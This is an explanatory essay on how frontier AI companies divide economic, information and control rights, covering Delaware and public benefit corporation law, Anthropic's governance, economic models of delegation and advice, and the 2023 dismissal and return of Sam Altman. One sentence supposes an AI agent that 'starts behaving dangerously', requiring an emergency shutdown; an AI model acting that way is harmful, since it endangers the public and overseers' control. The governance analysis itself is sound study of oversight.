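# Information rights and control rights in frontier AI companies

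## Economic, information and control rights: the background

A frontier AI company builds the most capable artificial intelligence systems of its day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two examples. Like any company, each has to allocate economic, information and control rights, which it can give to different people. An economic right is a claim on the company's profits or the value of its shares. An information right is a legal or contractual entitlement to learn or inspect what the company knows. A control right is the power to make, block or reverse a decision, or to appoint and remove the people who make it.

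Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, as Anthropic notes in an account of its own governance, so Delaware's corporation statute sets the starting rules.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

People who invest in a company receive shares. Shareholders elect a board of directors once a year, and under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, creates the company's classes of shares and sets their votes. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* places the corporation's "business and affairs" under the board's management or direction. The board usually picks the chief executive and other officers, who hire everyone else.

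Shareholders elect the directors and vote on only a few other matters, such as changes to the charter, mergers, sales of substantially all the company's assets, and dissolution. Most of these matters also need the board's approval. Shareholders can amend the bylaws, the company's internal rulebook. They can also remove directors by majority vote, normally without giving a reason, though they usually need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. A shareholder who thinks a new AI model is too dangerous to release therefore cannot order the company to hold it back. She can complain, sell her shares, or try to replace the directors, which requires a majority.

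A charter can change much of this. It can let one class of shares elect its own directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. It can also give some directors more votes than others. Anthropic and OpenAI both depart from the usual pattern. A body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), appoints OpenAI's directors.

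### How the three rights come apart

Suppose a small company called Plover trains AI models. It borrows $2 million from a lender who takes 3% of each year's profit instead of fixed interest. The lender has only an economic right. The lender earns more when Plover's profit rises, but has no vote and learns only what Plover chooses to share. A Delaware charter can give lenders votes and inspection rights, but Plover's does not.

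Plover also lets a retired safety engineer attend its board meetings as an observer. She reads the same papers and hears the same arguments as the directors. She owns no shares and cannot vote, so she has an information right but no economic or control rights.

Finally, a local charity holds a single special share that elects two of Plover's three directors. The share pays no dividend and the charity cannot sell it, so the charity does not gain from Plover's profits. The share gives the charity almost nothing but control, except that Delaware gives every shareholder a narrow right to inspect company records. If the charity signed a proxy, a written authority to vote on its behalf, the proxy holder would have the vote without the inspection right.

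Real companies also separate voting rights from economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that preceded its sale of shares to the public, describes a share for its co-founders that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. Another class, held mostly by its strategic business partners, has the same economic rights as the ordinary shares but can vote only where the law requires it.

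### Where the rights are, and who can read them

Anyone who wants to know how a company divides these rights has to look in several places.

| Document | What it usually settles | Who can read it while the company is private |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The default rules, and some that no company can change | Anyone |
| Charter | Classes of shares and their votes; any public purpose | Anyone |
| Bylaws | Meetings, the number of directors, officers' duties | Directors, and shareholders who make a formal request |
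| Investor rights agreement | Financial reports, inspection visits and observer seats for particular investors | The parties |
| Voting agreement | How certain shareholders must vote, often on who joins the board | The parties |
| Employee share plan | Who receives shares, when they come to own them, what happens if they leave | The company and the employees in the plan |

Delaware keeps a copy of every charter as a permanent public record, under the Delaware Code's *Formation*. A company's bylaws may not contradict its charter. But reading only the charter can be misleading. Shareholders may sign a binding private agreement to vote a certain way, so two investors with 30% of the votes each may in practice be one bloc of 60%. A charter may also make its terms depend on outside events, including a decision by another person or body, provided that it sets out clearly how those events affect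 the terms. For instance, Plover's charter could double the votes of one class of shares whenever an outside panel declares an emergency.

The statute gives directors much broader access to company records than shareholders. A shareholder must make a written demand under oath, show a proper purpose and request records that relate specifically to that purpose. She can normally get only a fixed list of records, which includes board minutes, materials given to the board for its decisions, and three years of annual financial statements. To get more, she generally has to prove a compelling need to a court. A director may examine any corporate record for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and if the company refuses, it has to prove that the purpose is improper. Shareholders in an AI company therefore usually can't inspect the results of a dangerous-capability test if those results never went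 to the board.

When a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, where anyone may buy them, the public can learn more about it. Before listing, the company must file a public registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator. It attaches its charter, bylaws and important contracts as exhibits, so many private agreements become public. After listing, it publishes regular financial reports. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as McQue reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

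*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who expects listed AI companies to release "a lot more information", partly because the law requires it and partly because investors will keep asking. That seems likely for finances and governance. It is less certain for safety, since securities law is mainly about what matters to someone deciding whether to buy or sell the shares, which may or may not include a worrying test result. Listing does not in itself give investors control, because they get only the votes that the charter attaches to their class of share.

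### Fiduciary duty and the public benefit corporation

Directors manage other people's money, so they owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the interests of the corporation and its shareholders ahead of their own. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* presents the business judgment rule as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully, which means that a court will not ask whether it would have decided differently.

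A charter may also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Directors may rely in good faith on what officers and employees report to them. So if Plover's officers give the board a reassuring safety report, and the directors honestly believe it and approve a release, the directors have probably breached no duty, even if the report was wrong.

In an ordinary company, directors' duties favour the shareholders' financial interest, most strongly when someone offers to buy the business. Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter in 2022. He argues that the offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

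In Delaware, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a specific public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

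The statute leaves the meaning of "balance" loose. Directors satisfy their duties in a balancing decision if they are informed, have no conflicting interest, and do not reach a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director who strikes the balance badly but honestly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so a charter can shield her from damages here as well. The PBC form mainly gives directors permission to decide either way. It legally protects a board that turns down a profitable release for the public's sake, and probably also protects a board that goes ahead with it.

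Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance. The statute provides that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by the company's product may still have an ordinary claim for the injury, but only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing itself. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. If a private PBC were worth $1 trillion, the plaintiffs would need $20 billion of its stock. If it were listed at the same value, they would need only $2 million, or 1/500,000 of the shares. Listing therefore lets many more shareholders sue, though they still face a standard that a moderately careful board should meet.

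PBCs also have to disclose little about their public benefit. At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement that sets out the board's chosen objectives and standards for measuring progress, gives the facts on that progress, and assesses it. The company has to publish the statement or obtain third-party certification only if its charter or bylaws require it. Delaware amended its corporation law in 2026, but according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), it changed only three sections, none of them on PBCs.

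There is little precedent for large, publicly traded PBCs. Ortutay notes that few PBCs have listed shares, and that those that do, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### Why the division matters for safety

Suppose an engineer testing Plover's next model finds that it gives usable help to someone trying to make a poison. At first, she may be the only person who knows. She cannot stop the release. The board can, but it doesn't meet until next month, and it reads what the officers send it. The investors gain if the model ships on time, and so does she, because she owns shares.

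The people a company might poison have no economic, information or control rights in it. Anthropic makes the economic argument that customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can bargain over what they get and what they risk, whereas the general public suffers harm it never agreed to. The greater that harm, the less reason there is to expect the ordinary rules of corporate governance to protect outsiders. Limited liability adds to the problem, because shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts and so can lose only what they invested, however much harm the company does to others.

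A reasonable reply is that investors do not want a disaster either, because accidents bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Anthropic holds that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, and that its safety research depends on revenue. A company raising money has an incentive to take that view, but it may well be right about day-to-day decisions. If so, the hard cases are a few large decisions, such as whether to release a model after an ambiguous test result when a rival is about to launch.

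How to fix Plover depends on what went wrong. If the engineer's finding never reaches the directors, the company needs a better information right. If they read it and ship the model anyway because each stands to make a fortune, more information won't help, and the remedy has to address who the directors are and how the company pays them.

Judging whether a remedy works requires looking at safety outcomes. A safety outcome is something observable that bears on harm, such as a delayed release, a paused training run, an incident or its prompt disclosure. Charter clauses, new committees and promises to put humanity first are not safety outcomes. They may lead to safety outcomes, but showing that they do takes evidence. Safety outcomes can also be misread. A company may delay a release because it ran short of chips, and a year without reported incidents may only mean that incidents went unreported.

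### Who usually has what

The table shows the common pattern, but individual companies depart from it. Founders often keep extra votes through dual-class shares, a structure with two or more classes of shares that carry different voting rights. Trustees exist only where a company has set up a body like Anthropic's Trust. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that Trust's members have a contractual right to request information, with some exceptions.

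| | Economic rights | Information rights | Control rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Shares, often most of the company's value | Reports under contract, or public filings after listing; narrow inspection by statute | Votes for directors; large private investors may also have vetoes or a board seat |
| Employees | Shares or options that they earn over time | Few formal rights, though they may know the most about their own work | Little or none |
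| Founders | Large shareholdings | Wide, while they serve as officers or directors | Often extra votes, and often the top jobs |
| Directors | Often some pay in shares | Broad right to examine company records | Manage the company; appoint and dismiss its senior officers |
| Trustees | None, or almost none | What their agreement with the company provides | Elect and remove some or most of the directors |

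## Deciding who needs information and who needs a vote

Plover's directors have full formal power over the release of its next model, but the engineer who ran the poison test knows more about it than all of them together. Whoever designs the company could give her a vote, give the directors her results, or set a limit that binds everyone. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s, mostly with ordinary firms and financial advisers in mind. Their models leave out a great deal but are simple enough to work through by hand.

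### Why a board with all the votes may decide little

A person has formal control if the company's governing documents give them the right to decide, and effective control if their decisions hold in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call these "formal authority" and "real authority" and attribute the gap between them to differences in what people know.

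In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical at first, some of them very bad. Each can work to find out what the projects would yield. If the superior finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, the superior approves whatever he proposes, because choosing blindly could be worse. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

Suppose Plover's board has a 20% chance of understanding a release decision for itself and the officers have a 90% chance. The board gets its first choice 20% of the time. The officers' proposal goes through in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), and in the other 8% nothing happens.

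If Plover moved the vote from the board to the officers, the outcome would change only when both sides understood the decision, which happens 18% of the time, and disagreed about it. Aghion and Tirole's equations imply that, with everyone's effort held fixed, the vote is worth E × e × (1 − α) × B to the board. Here E and e are the chances that the board and the officers understand the decision, B is the board's gain from its favourite project, and α is the fraction of that gain it can expect from the officers' favourite. Because the terms multiply, raising the board's chance of understanding from 20% to 80% makes its vote four times as valuable, and at 0% the vote is worth nothing to it.

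However, a board that investigates more also overrules its officers more, which gives them less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always give its superiors slightly too much to supervise, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere. They limit this conclusion to open-ended work, where nobody knows in advance which choice is wrong. When everyone does know, as with embezzlement, more checking improves behaviour. Plover's board can therefore check closely whether staff ran the required safety tests without discouraging much initiative. But if it second-guesses which new hazards the researchers look for, they are more likely to stop looking.

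Information is one source of effective control, and the ability of staff to threaten to leave is another. OpenAI's board had the votes to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days.

### Advice, delegation and proof

Suppose the board must choose how widely to release a model, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody at once). The right level, x, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the officers know it. The board's loss is the square of the distance between its choice and x, so a release at 0.7 when 0.5 was right gives a loss of 0.04. The officers want a slightly wider release, x + b, where b measures how far their interests diverge from the board's.

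If the board lets the officers decide, they choose x + b and the board loses b² every time. If it keeps the decision and asks for their opinion, it has to work out how much to believe. If it took exact figures at face value, officers who knew that x was 0.4 would report 0.4 + b. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an adviser in this position ends up reporting only a range that contains the true value.

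With b = 0.1, only two statements are credible, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The board responds with the midpoint of whichever range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. Officers who know that x is exactly 0.3 want 0.4, which is equally far from both, so they gain nothing by lying. Below 0.3 they prefer the low answer, and above it the high one. In general, the number of ranges, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and the board's average loss is

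1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

For b = 0.1, N is 2 and the board loses 0.031 on average. It would lose only 0.01, about a third as much, by delegating to the officers. For b = 0.3, N is 1, so nothing the officers say is credible. The board picks 0.5 and loses 0.083 on average, slightly less than the 0.09 it would lose by delegating.

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) compares these options and adds a third, in which the informed party decides freely up to a ceiling of 1 − b. For b up to one half, the ceiling reduces the loss from b² to b² − 4b³/3.

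| Divergence (b) | Board decides on unverified advice | Officers decide | Officers decide, up to a ceiling | Board decides on verified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0 |

Free delegation beats advice until b reaches about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the officers' advice is worthless, but the board should still let them decide because it gains more from their knowledge than it loses from their bias. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) also finds, for a wider class of cases, that delegation beats advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

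As the last column shows, a board that can see x for itself and keeps the vote loses nothing, however biased the officers are. Compared with the better of free delegation and advice, verified information reduces the board's loss by 0.0025 when b is 0.05 and by 0.083 when b is 0.3. The board therefore gains more from an information right as its interests diverge from the officers', up to the point where it would do as well by ignoring them. A board can manage without the raw test results if it trusts its officers, but otherwise it should put access to those results ahead of almost anything else.

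Verification limits how far the officers can mislead the board. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) contrasts unverifiable advice with an older approach in which the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie. If Plover's board knows that a poison test took place, it can treat a missing result as a bad one, but it cannot do that with a test it has never heard of or one that nobody ran. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) studies advisers who must spend resources to learn anything and finds that they pass on all they learn. On that account, the gaps in the board's knowledge come from the choice of what to investigate, so an information right should include some say over which tests happen.

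A little independent knowledge can also backfire. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) finds that an expert's reports may become less informative when the decision-maker has imperfect information of her own. A board that hires a part-time technical adviser may therefore hear less from its officers than it did before.

Many release decisions are also closer to a yes-or-no choice than to choosing a point on a scale. *Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) finds that for such decisions, an uninformed superior who listens to advice gets the same outcome as one who delegates. Either way, a more biased adviser gets more bad projects accepted. In this model, a board vote on each release adds nothing unless the directors know something the officers did not tell them.

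Dessein is similarly doubtful about vetoes. A superior who keeps a veto is usually worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, probably because officers who expect a veto distort their proposals to avoid it. People who want a safety veto usually have such extreme conflicts in mind, so his result limits their argument but doesn't refute it.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which managers could either keep a decision and listen to a better-informed worker, or delegate it. Managers who delegated could first remove some of the three options. Manager and worker wanted the same option in three of the four possible situations and opposite ones in the fourth. In theory, a manager who delegates should leave all the options open if the chance of agreement is above 70%, remove the option the worker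 prefers in the fourth situation if it is between about 52% and 70%, and leave the worker no choice if it is lower. Managers restricted workers more as conflict became more likely, but they often kept the decision themselves, and their choice between listening and delegating did not clearly follow the degree of conflict.

Workers in the experiment almost always told the truth when interests agreed, and distorted it when interests clashed. If officers behave the same way, years of accurate reports to the board are weak evidence that officers will report accurately when a test result threatens a launch.

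### When a stricter board hears less

The discussion so far has assumed that the officers have no say in whether the board learns x. In practice, directors depend heavily on the chief executive for what they know about the company. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a board that both advises the chief executive and may overrule him. If he tells the board what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for the board to overrule him. A more independent board is more willing to overrule him, and past some level of independence he stops telling it anything.

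Adams and Ferreira's equations give a rough estimate of how strong this effect is. Suppose the chief executive's preferences differ from the shareholders' by 0.1 on the same scale as before. Telling the board what he knows improves its advice by 0.0525. With a fully independent board, it also raises the chance that the board takes over from 1% to about 4%. He gains from staying silent only if he values being in charge at more than about 1.7, roughly twenty times the loss from deciding with no information at all. This threshold depends on the 4% figure, which comes from their assumption about how difficult monitoring is. If directors could step in more easily, he would stay silent even if he valued being in charge much less.

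Aghion and Tirole found a related effect further down the hierarchy. In their model, a subordinate shares information early only if his superior's preferred choice would give him a large enough fraction of the benefit he would get from his own. The more likely he is to become informed, the larger that fraction must be. An officer with a 90% chance of becoming informed would need more than 90% of the benefit. Someone with an irrevocable right to make the decision loses nothing by sharing. Plover might learn more from its engineer if no manager could reverse her finding that a test was incomplete.

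Adams and Ferreira consider splitting the board in two, as Germany does, with one board advising the chief executive and a supervisory board monitoring him. He then tells the advisers everything, and the supervisors can be fully independent. But the supervisors may hear little, because the arrangement works only if the advisers do not pass on what they learn. Adams and Ferreira also warn that greater independence is not enough to improve governance if directors have no better access to information. A company that wants a strict board should therefore give it a source of information that the chief executive does not control.

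Baldenius and Meng (2010) point out in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* that a chief executive facing a strict board may also protect his position by choosing complex projects that increase his information advantage. A frontier model is among the hardest projects for an outsider to judge, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

### Control that shifts with events

A company can give control to different people in different circumstances. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) describes a founder who has an idea but no money, and an investor who has money and cares only about financial returns. The founder also enjoys running the business. They cannot write a contract that specifies the right action for every future, but they can agree in advance that who decides will depend on a signal they both see, such as the first year's profits.

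Control should go to whichever of the founder and the investor tends to prefer the actions that are best for the two of them together. When that depends on how things turn out, control should shift between them based on a signal of the outcome. Ordinary debt works this way. The owner runs the business as long as she pays, and the creditors gain power over it if she defaults.

Kaplan and Strömberg's *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003) examines whether real contracts follow this pattern, using the terms of 213 investments in 119 young companies by 14 American venture capital firms. The contracts allocated cash flow, board seats, votes and liquidation rights separately, with liquidation rights determining who collects first if the company is sold or closed. Investors held a majority of board seats in about a quarter of the cases and founders in about one in seven. In the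 remaining three-fifths, neither side had a majority, and outside directors could cast the deciding votes.

Many of these rights depended on the company's financial and non-financial performance. If the company did badly, the venture capitalists took full control. As it improved, the founders gained more control, and if it did very well, the investors kept their share of the proceeds but gave up most of their control and liquidation rights. Lawyers were therefore routinely splitting up these rights and attaching conditions to them more than twenty years ago. But the contracts protected the investors' money, and the study offers no evidence that similar terms would protect anyone else.

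For safety, the trigger might be a test result instead of a missed sales target. Plover's charter could give the charity's directors sole power over releases once a model passes a set score on a poison-making test. This requires that both sides can observe the result and that the side losing control cannot manipulate it. If Plover's officers run the test, they can keep control by testing less thoroughly so that the model scores lower.

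### Where an AI company strains the models

**Hazards that nobody has noticed.** In the advice model, somebody always knows x. But a frontier company may release a model with an ability that neither its officers nor its engineers have noticed, and a right to information is useless when nobody has the information. Aghion and Tirole allow for shared ignorance, but in their model it leads to inaction, which does no harm. A company with a launch date and a close rival is more likely to release the model anyway. The default therefore matters as much as the vote, and a designer can reverse it by requiring explicit approval before release.

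Aghion and Tirole mention a stronger version in a footnote. A superior who cannot judge the options herself can still refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the harmful option. This rule works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, but Plover's directors could use it without understanding much machine learning, as long as someone they trust can check the evidence.

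The same uncertainty also makes two of their recommendations conflict. They expect superiors to delegate innovative decisions, where a boss's experience counts for little, and to keep decisions that affect many people outside the subordinate's unit. Releasing a frontier model is both kinds of decision. A sensible compromise is to leave the research to the people doing it and keep the release decision higher up.

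**Harm to outsiders.** The earlier table shows the board's losses. Suppose now that x is the release that would be best for the public. Plover's directors want 0.2 more than that, its officers want 0.3 more, and a body of trustees wants exactly x. The same formulas then give the public's average loss.

| Who decides | What they have to go on | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | Full knowledge | 0.090 |
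| Trustees | Officers' unverified advice | 0.083 |
| Directors | Officers' unverified advice | 0.071 |
| Officers, below a ceiling of 0.7 set by trustees | Full knowledge | 0.054 |
| Directors | Verified information | 0.040 |
| Trustees | Verified information | 0 |

Even when directors are perfectly informed, the public loses 0.04, because the directors use what they know to get what they want. Trustees with the right goals but no evidence do worse than more commercially minded directors, because the officers' goals are too far from the trustees' for anything the officers say to be credible. Dessein also found cases in which a superior does best by handing the decision to an intermediary. But these directors would rather leave the decision to the officers, which would return the public's loss to 0.09, so the company would have to forbid them to delegate it.

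Squared losses also treat too wide and too narrow a release as equally bad. If too wide a release kills people and too narrow a release loses revenue, the officers are biased toward the more dangerous error, and delegation stops being the better choice well before b reaches 0.289. A ceiling then looks better, although setting one in advance requires some idea of the worst that could happen.

Courts can make decision-makers bear some of the harm from their decisions. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for tying liability to effective control, so that directors, parent companies or creditors would face more liability if they had few activities to oversee. This gives them a reason to monitor those activities closely, but it may also encourage them to reduce their liability by taking on more activities than anyone could expect them to monitor.

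**Decisions within hours.** If someone steals a model or an agent starts behaving dangerously, the company may have to act before the board can meet. Aghion and Tirole find that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely a superior is to approve it without much investigation. They also suggest that a subordinate whose project doesn't serve the superior's interests might deliberately propose it late to leave less time for objections. Directors who receive a release proposal the night before launch should probably treat the timing as a warning.

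In emergencies, the subordinate can act first and the superior can reverse the decision later, though reversing it causes some loss. In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the superior steps in only when the stakes exceed that loss. This suits a shutdown better than a release, because Plover can restart a model that an engineer switched off by mistake but cannot recall model weights that strangers have downloaded. An on-call engineer could therefore have the power to stop a model at once, while only the board could restart it.

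### Questions to ask about each stakeholder

A designer can put the same questions to every investor, employee, founder, director and trustee:

1. **What does she already know, and can she prove it?** An engineer with test results needs a safe route to someone who can act on them more than she needs further reports.
2. **How far do her interests lie from those of the people who inform her?** If they are close, a summary or plain delegation may do. If they are far apart, she needs the underlying evidence and some say over which tests happen.
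3. **If she knew and disagreed, could she change the outcome?** One small shareholder among thousands could not, and would have little reason to read a safety report closely. A director with a casting vote could.
4. **Would more power make others tell her less?** If so, she needs a source of information that they do not control.
5. **Whose losses does she count?** Someone who gains from a release and bears none of the harm will not protect outsiders merely because she is well informed.
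6. **Can she act in time, and what happens if she does nothing?** If she cannot, someone closer needs the power to stop things, or the default should be to wait.

Plover's charity, which elects two of the three directors, does well on the third and fifth questions and badly on the second. Its goals are very different from the officers', and it depends on them for nearly all its information. Electing the third director as well would add little. The charity would gain more from the right to commission its own test of each new model and to see the results before the board votes.

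## Finding out who can decide in practice

Plover's charity elects two of the three directors, so on paper it can stop any release. In practice, it can do so only if the directors hear of the danger before the launch, the engineers carry out the order to stop, and the people who supply Plover's money and computers are unable or unwilling to force the directors to back down.

Effective control varies by decision. A board may be able to delay a product for two months but not to dismiss the chief executive. Tracing one decision from the order to the result is therefore more useful than asking who controls the company in general.

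### A test for one decision

For a decision such as halting a release, the questions are:

1. Who may order it? The charter and bylaws usually answer this. Count the directors, including any vacancies, and note whose single vote would change the result.
2. Who else has to agree? Contracts with investors, suppliers and large customers may contain vetoes that the charter doesn't mention.
3. Who will learn of the problem in time? Compare the day on which the people with the vote would hear of it with the day on which the release becomes irreversible.
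4. Who has to carry out the order, and could they stall?
5. Who could defeat the decision by withdrawing labour, money or computing power? For each of them, estimate how soon the withdrawal would hurt, what it would cost them, and whether they have somewhere else to go.

The fifth question takes the most judgement. A threat to leave is credible only if the person would be better off leaving than accepting the decision. Suppose a Plover engineer would forfeit $400,000 of shares by resigning, and a halt would cost her a $50,000 bonus. She will probably complain and stay. If a rival offers to replace the forfeited shares, she loses almost nothing by leaving, and even a small grievance may be enough to make her go. If most of her colleagues seem about to leave, the shares she would keep by staying lose their value, so she has a reason to leave too, whatever she thinks of the decision.

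The table applies the fifth question to two decisions that Plover's board might take. Plover has enough cash for five months and rents its computers from a cloud company, which can cancel on 30 days' notice.

| Who might resist | How soon it would hurt | Halting a release for eight weeks | Dismissing the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Two weeks | They lose a bonus and probably stay | They may follow her to a rival |
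| Investors | Five months | The halt ends before the cash does | They may refuse to put in more money |
| Cloud company | 30 days | Plover still pays its bills, so it has little reason to cancel | It could hire her and her team |

Plover's charity probably has effective control over the halt but not the dismissal, even though the same two votes decide both. Anyone applying the test to a real company should ask for evidence at each step, including the contracts themselves and an account of the last time the board overruled the officers.

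### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, a structure its founders chose to keep investors from controlling it. Under the bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left that year, reducing the board from nine to six. The six were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman and president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four of the six turned against Altman, the smallest possible majority. On a board of nine, they would have needed a fifth vote.

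On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, the board dismissed Altman on a video call. He had five to ten minutes' notice. Half an hour later the directors announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that they no longer had confidence in him. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $10 billion to OpenAI in cash and computing credits, received little notice. Within hours Brockman resigned, as did research director Jakub Pachocki and two other researchers.

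By Saturday 18 November the directors were discussing Altman's return. The Verge reported at the time that they had agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but then missed the deadline to do so. Several investors, including Thrive Capital, were pressing for his reinstatement, and investors had prepared a list of possible new directors.

On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediating. Murati and two other senior executives wanted a new board. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, after two other candidates had reportedly turned them down.

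On Monday 20 November Microsoft gave Altman, Brockman and several of the researchers who had resigned jobs in a new AI research team. The same day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, about 97%, signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts the number of signatures above 750. Sutskever signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Altman and Brockman had by then lost their board seats, so the other three directors could still outvote Sutskever. They kept the formal power to shut Altman out, but if the employees who signed had carried out their threat, the company would have had about 25 employees left.

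By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, chaired a new board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal to keep his seat. The dismissal still had some lasting effect, as Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being and Altman accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. Microsoft, which had wanted a seat, soon received a non-voting observer position.

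WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024 and found that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". This leaves open whether his behaviour justified removal without requiring it. Altman then rejoined the board along with three new directors. According to The New Yorker in April 2026, OpenAI released no written report. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputed this. Outsiders therefore can't check whether WilmerHale rejected the old board's account of his candour or accepted it and thought dismissal too severe.

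### What the trial added

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The case concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but lawyers also questioned under oath most of the people at the centre of the 2023 crisis.

Robertson and Lopatto reported in The Verge that Toner testified she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed". In 2024 she had also said that Altman withheld his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and gave directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. On the third question of the test, then, the directors would not have learned of ChatGPT's release in time to hold it back, although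 they had full legal power to do so.

By the autumn of 2023 the directors knew more. In a deposition taken in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo, with screenshots, only to the independent directors. The New Yorker has described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others compiled, which may be a larger collection of the same material. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain*, Toner testified that the documents behind the decision came from Murati as well as Sutskever. Under Adams and Ferreira's model, a strict board should have a source of information that the chief executive does not control. The board now had one, but it consisted of two people who had to go on working at OpenAI.

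Murati's position shows how fragile this was. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person". But the trial evidence also shows that in November 2023 she was discussing Altman's possible return with him while privately supporting the board's decision. Fortune (2026) quotes an exchange from those days in which Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

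The testimony also corrects some early accounts of why the board acted. Toner testified that the dismissal resulted from a pattern of behaviour, including problems with "honesty and candor", and not from any single event. In the week of the crisis, reporters had linked it to a research breakthrough called Q*, while others pointed to Altman's reduction of Sutskever's role in October 2023. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so they began long before October. These witnesses had reasons to present their decision as considered, but Murati, who went on to press for a new board that weekend, gave a similar account of Altman's conduct.

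Sutskever's deposition suggests that the idea of a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic after the dismissal got further than early reports indicated. Those reports said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to negotiate. According to Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever told the lawyers that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". A merger would have given the board a second set of researchers and managers when its own were about to leave. But the directors were looking for allies after the dismissal, when they had little left to bargain with.

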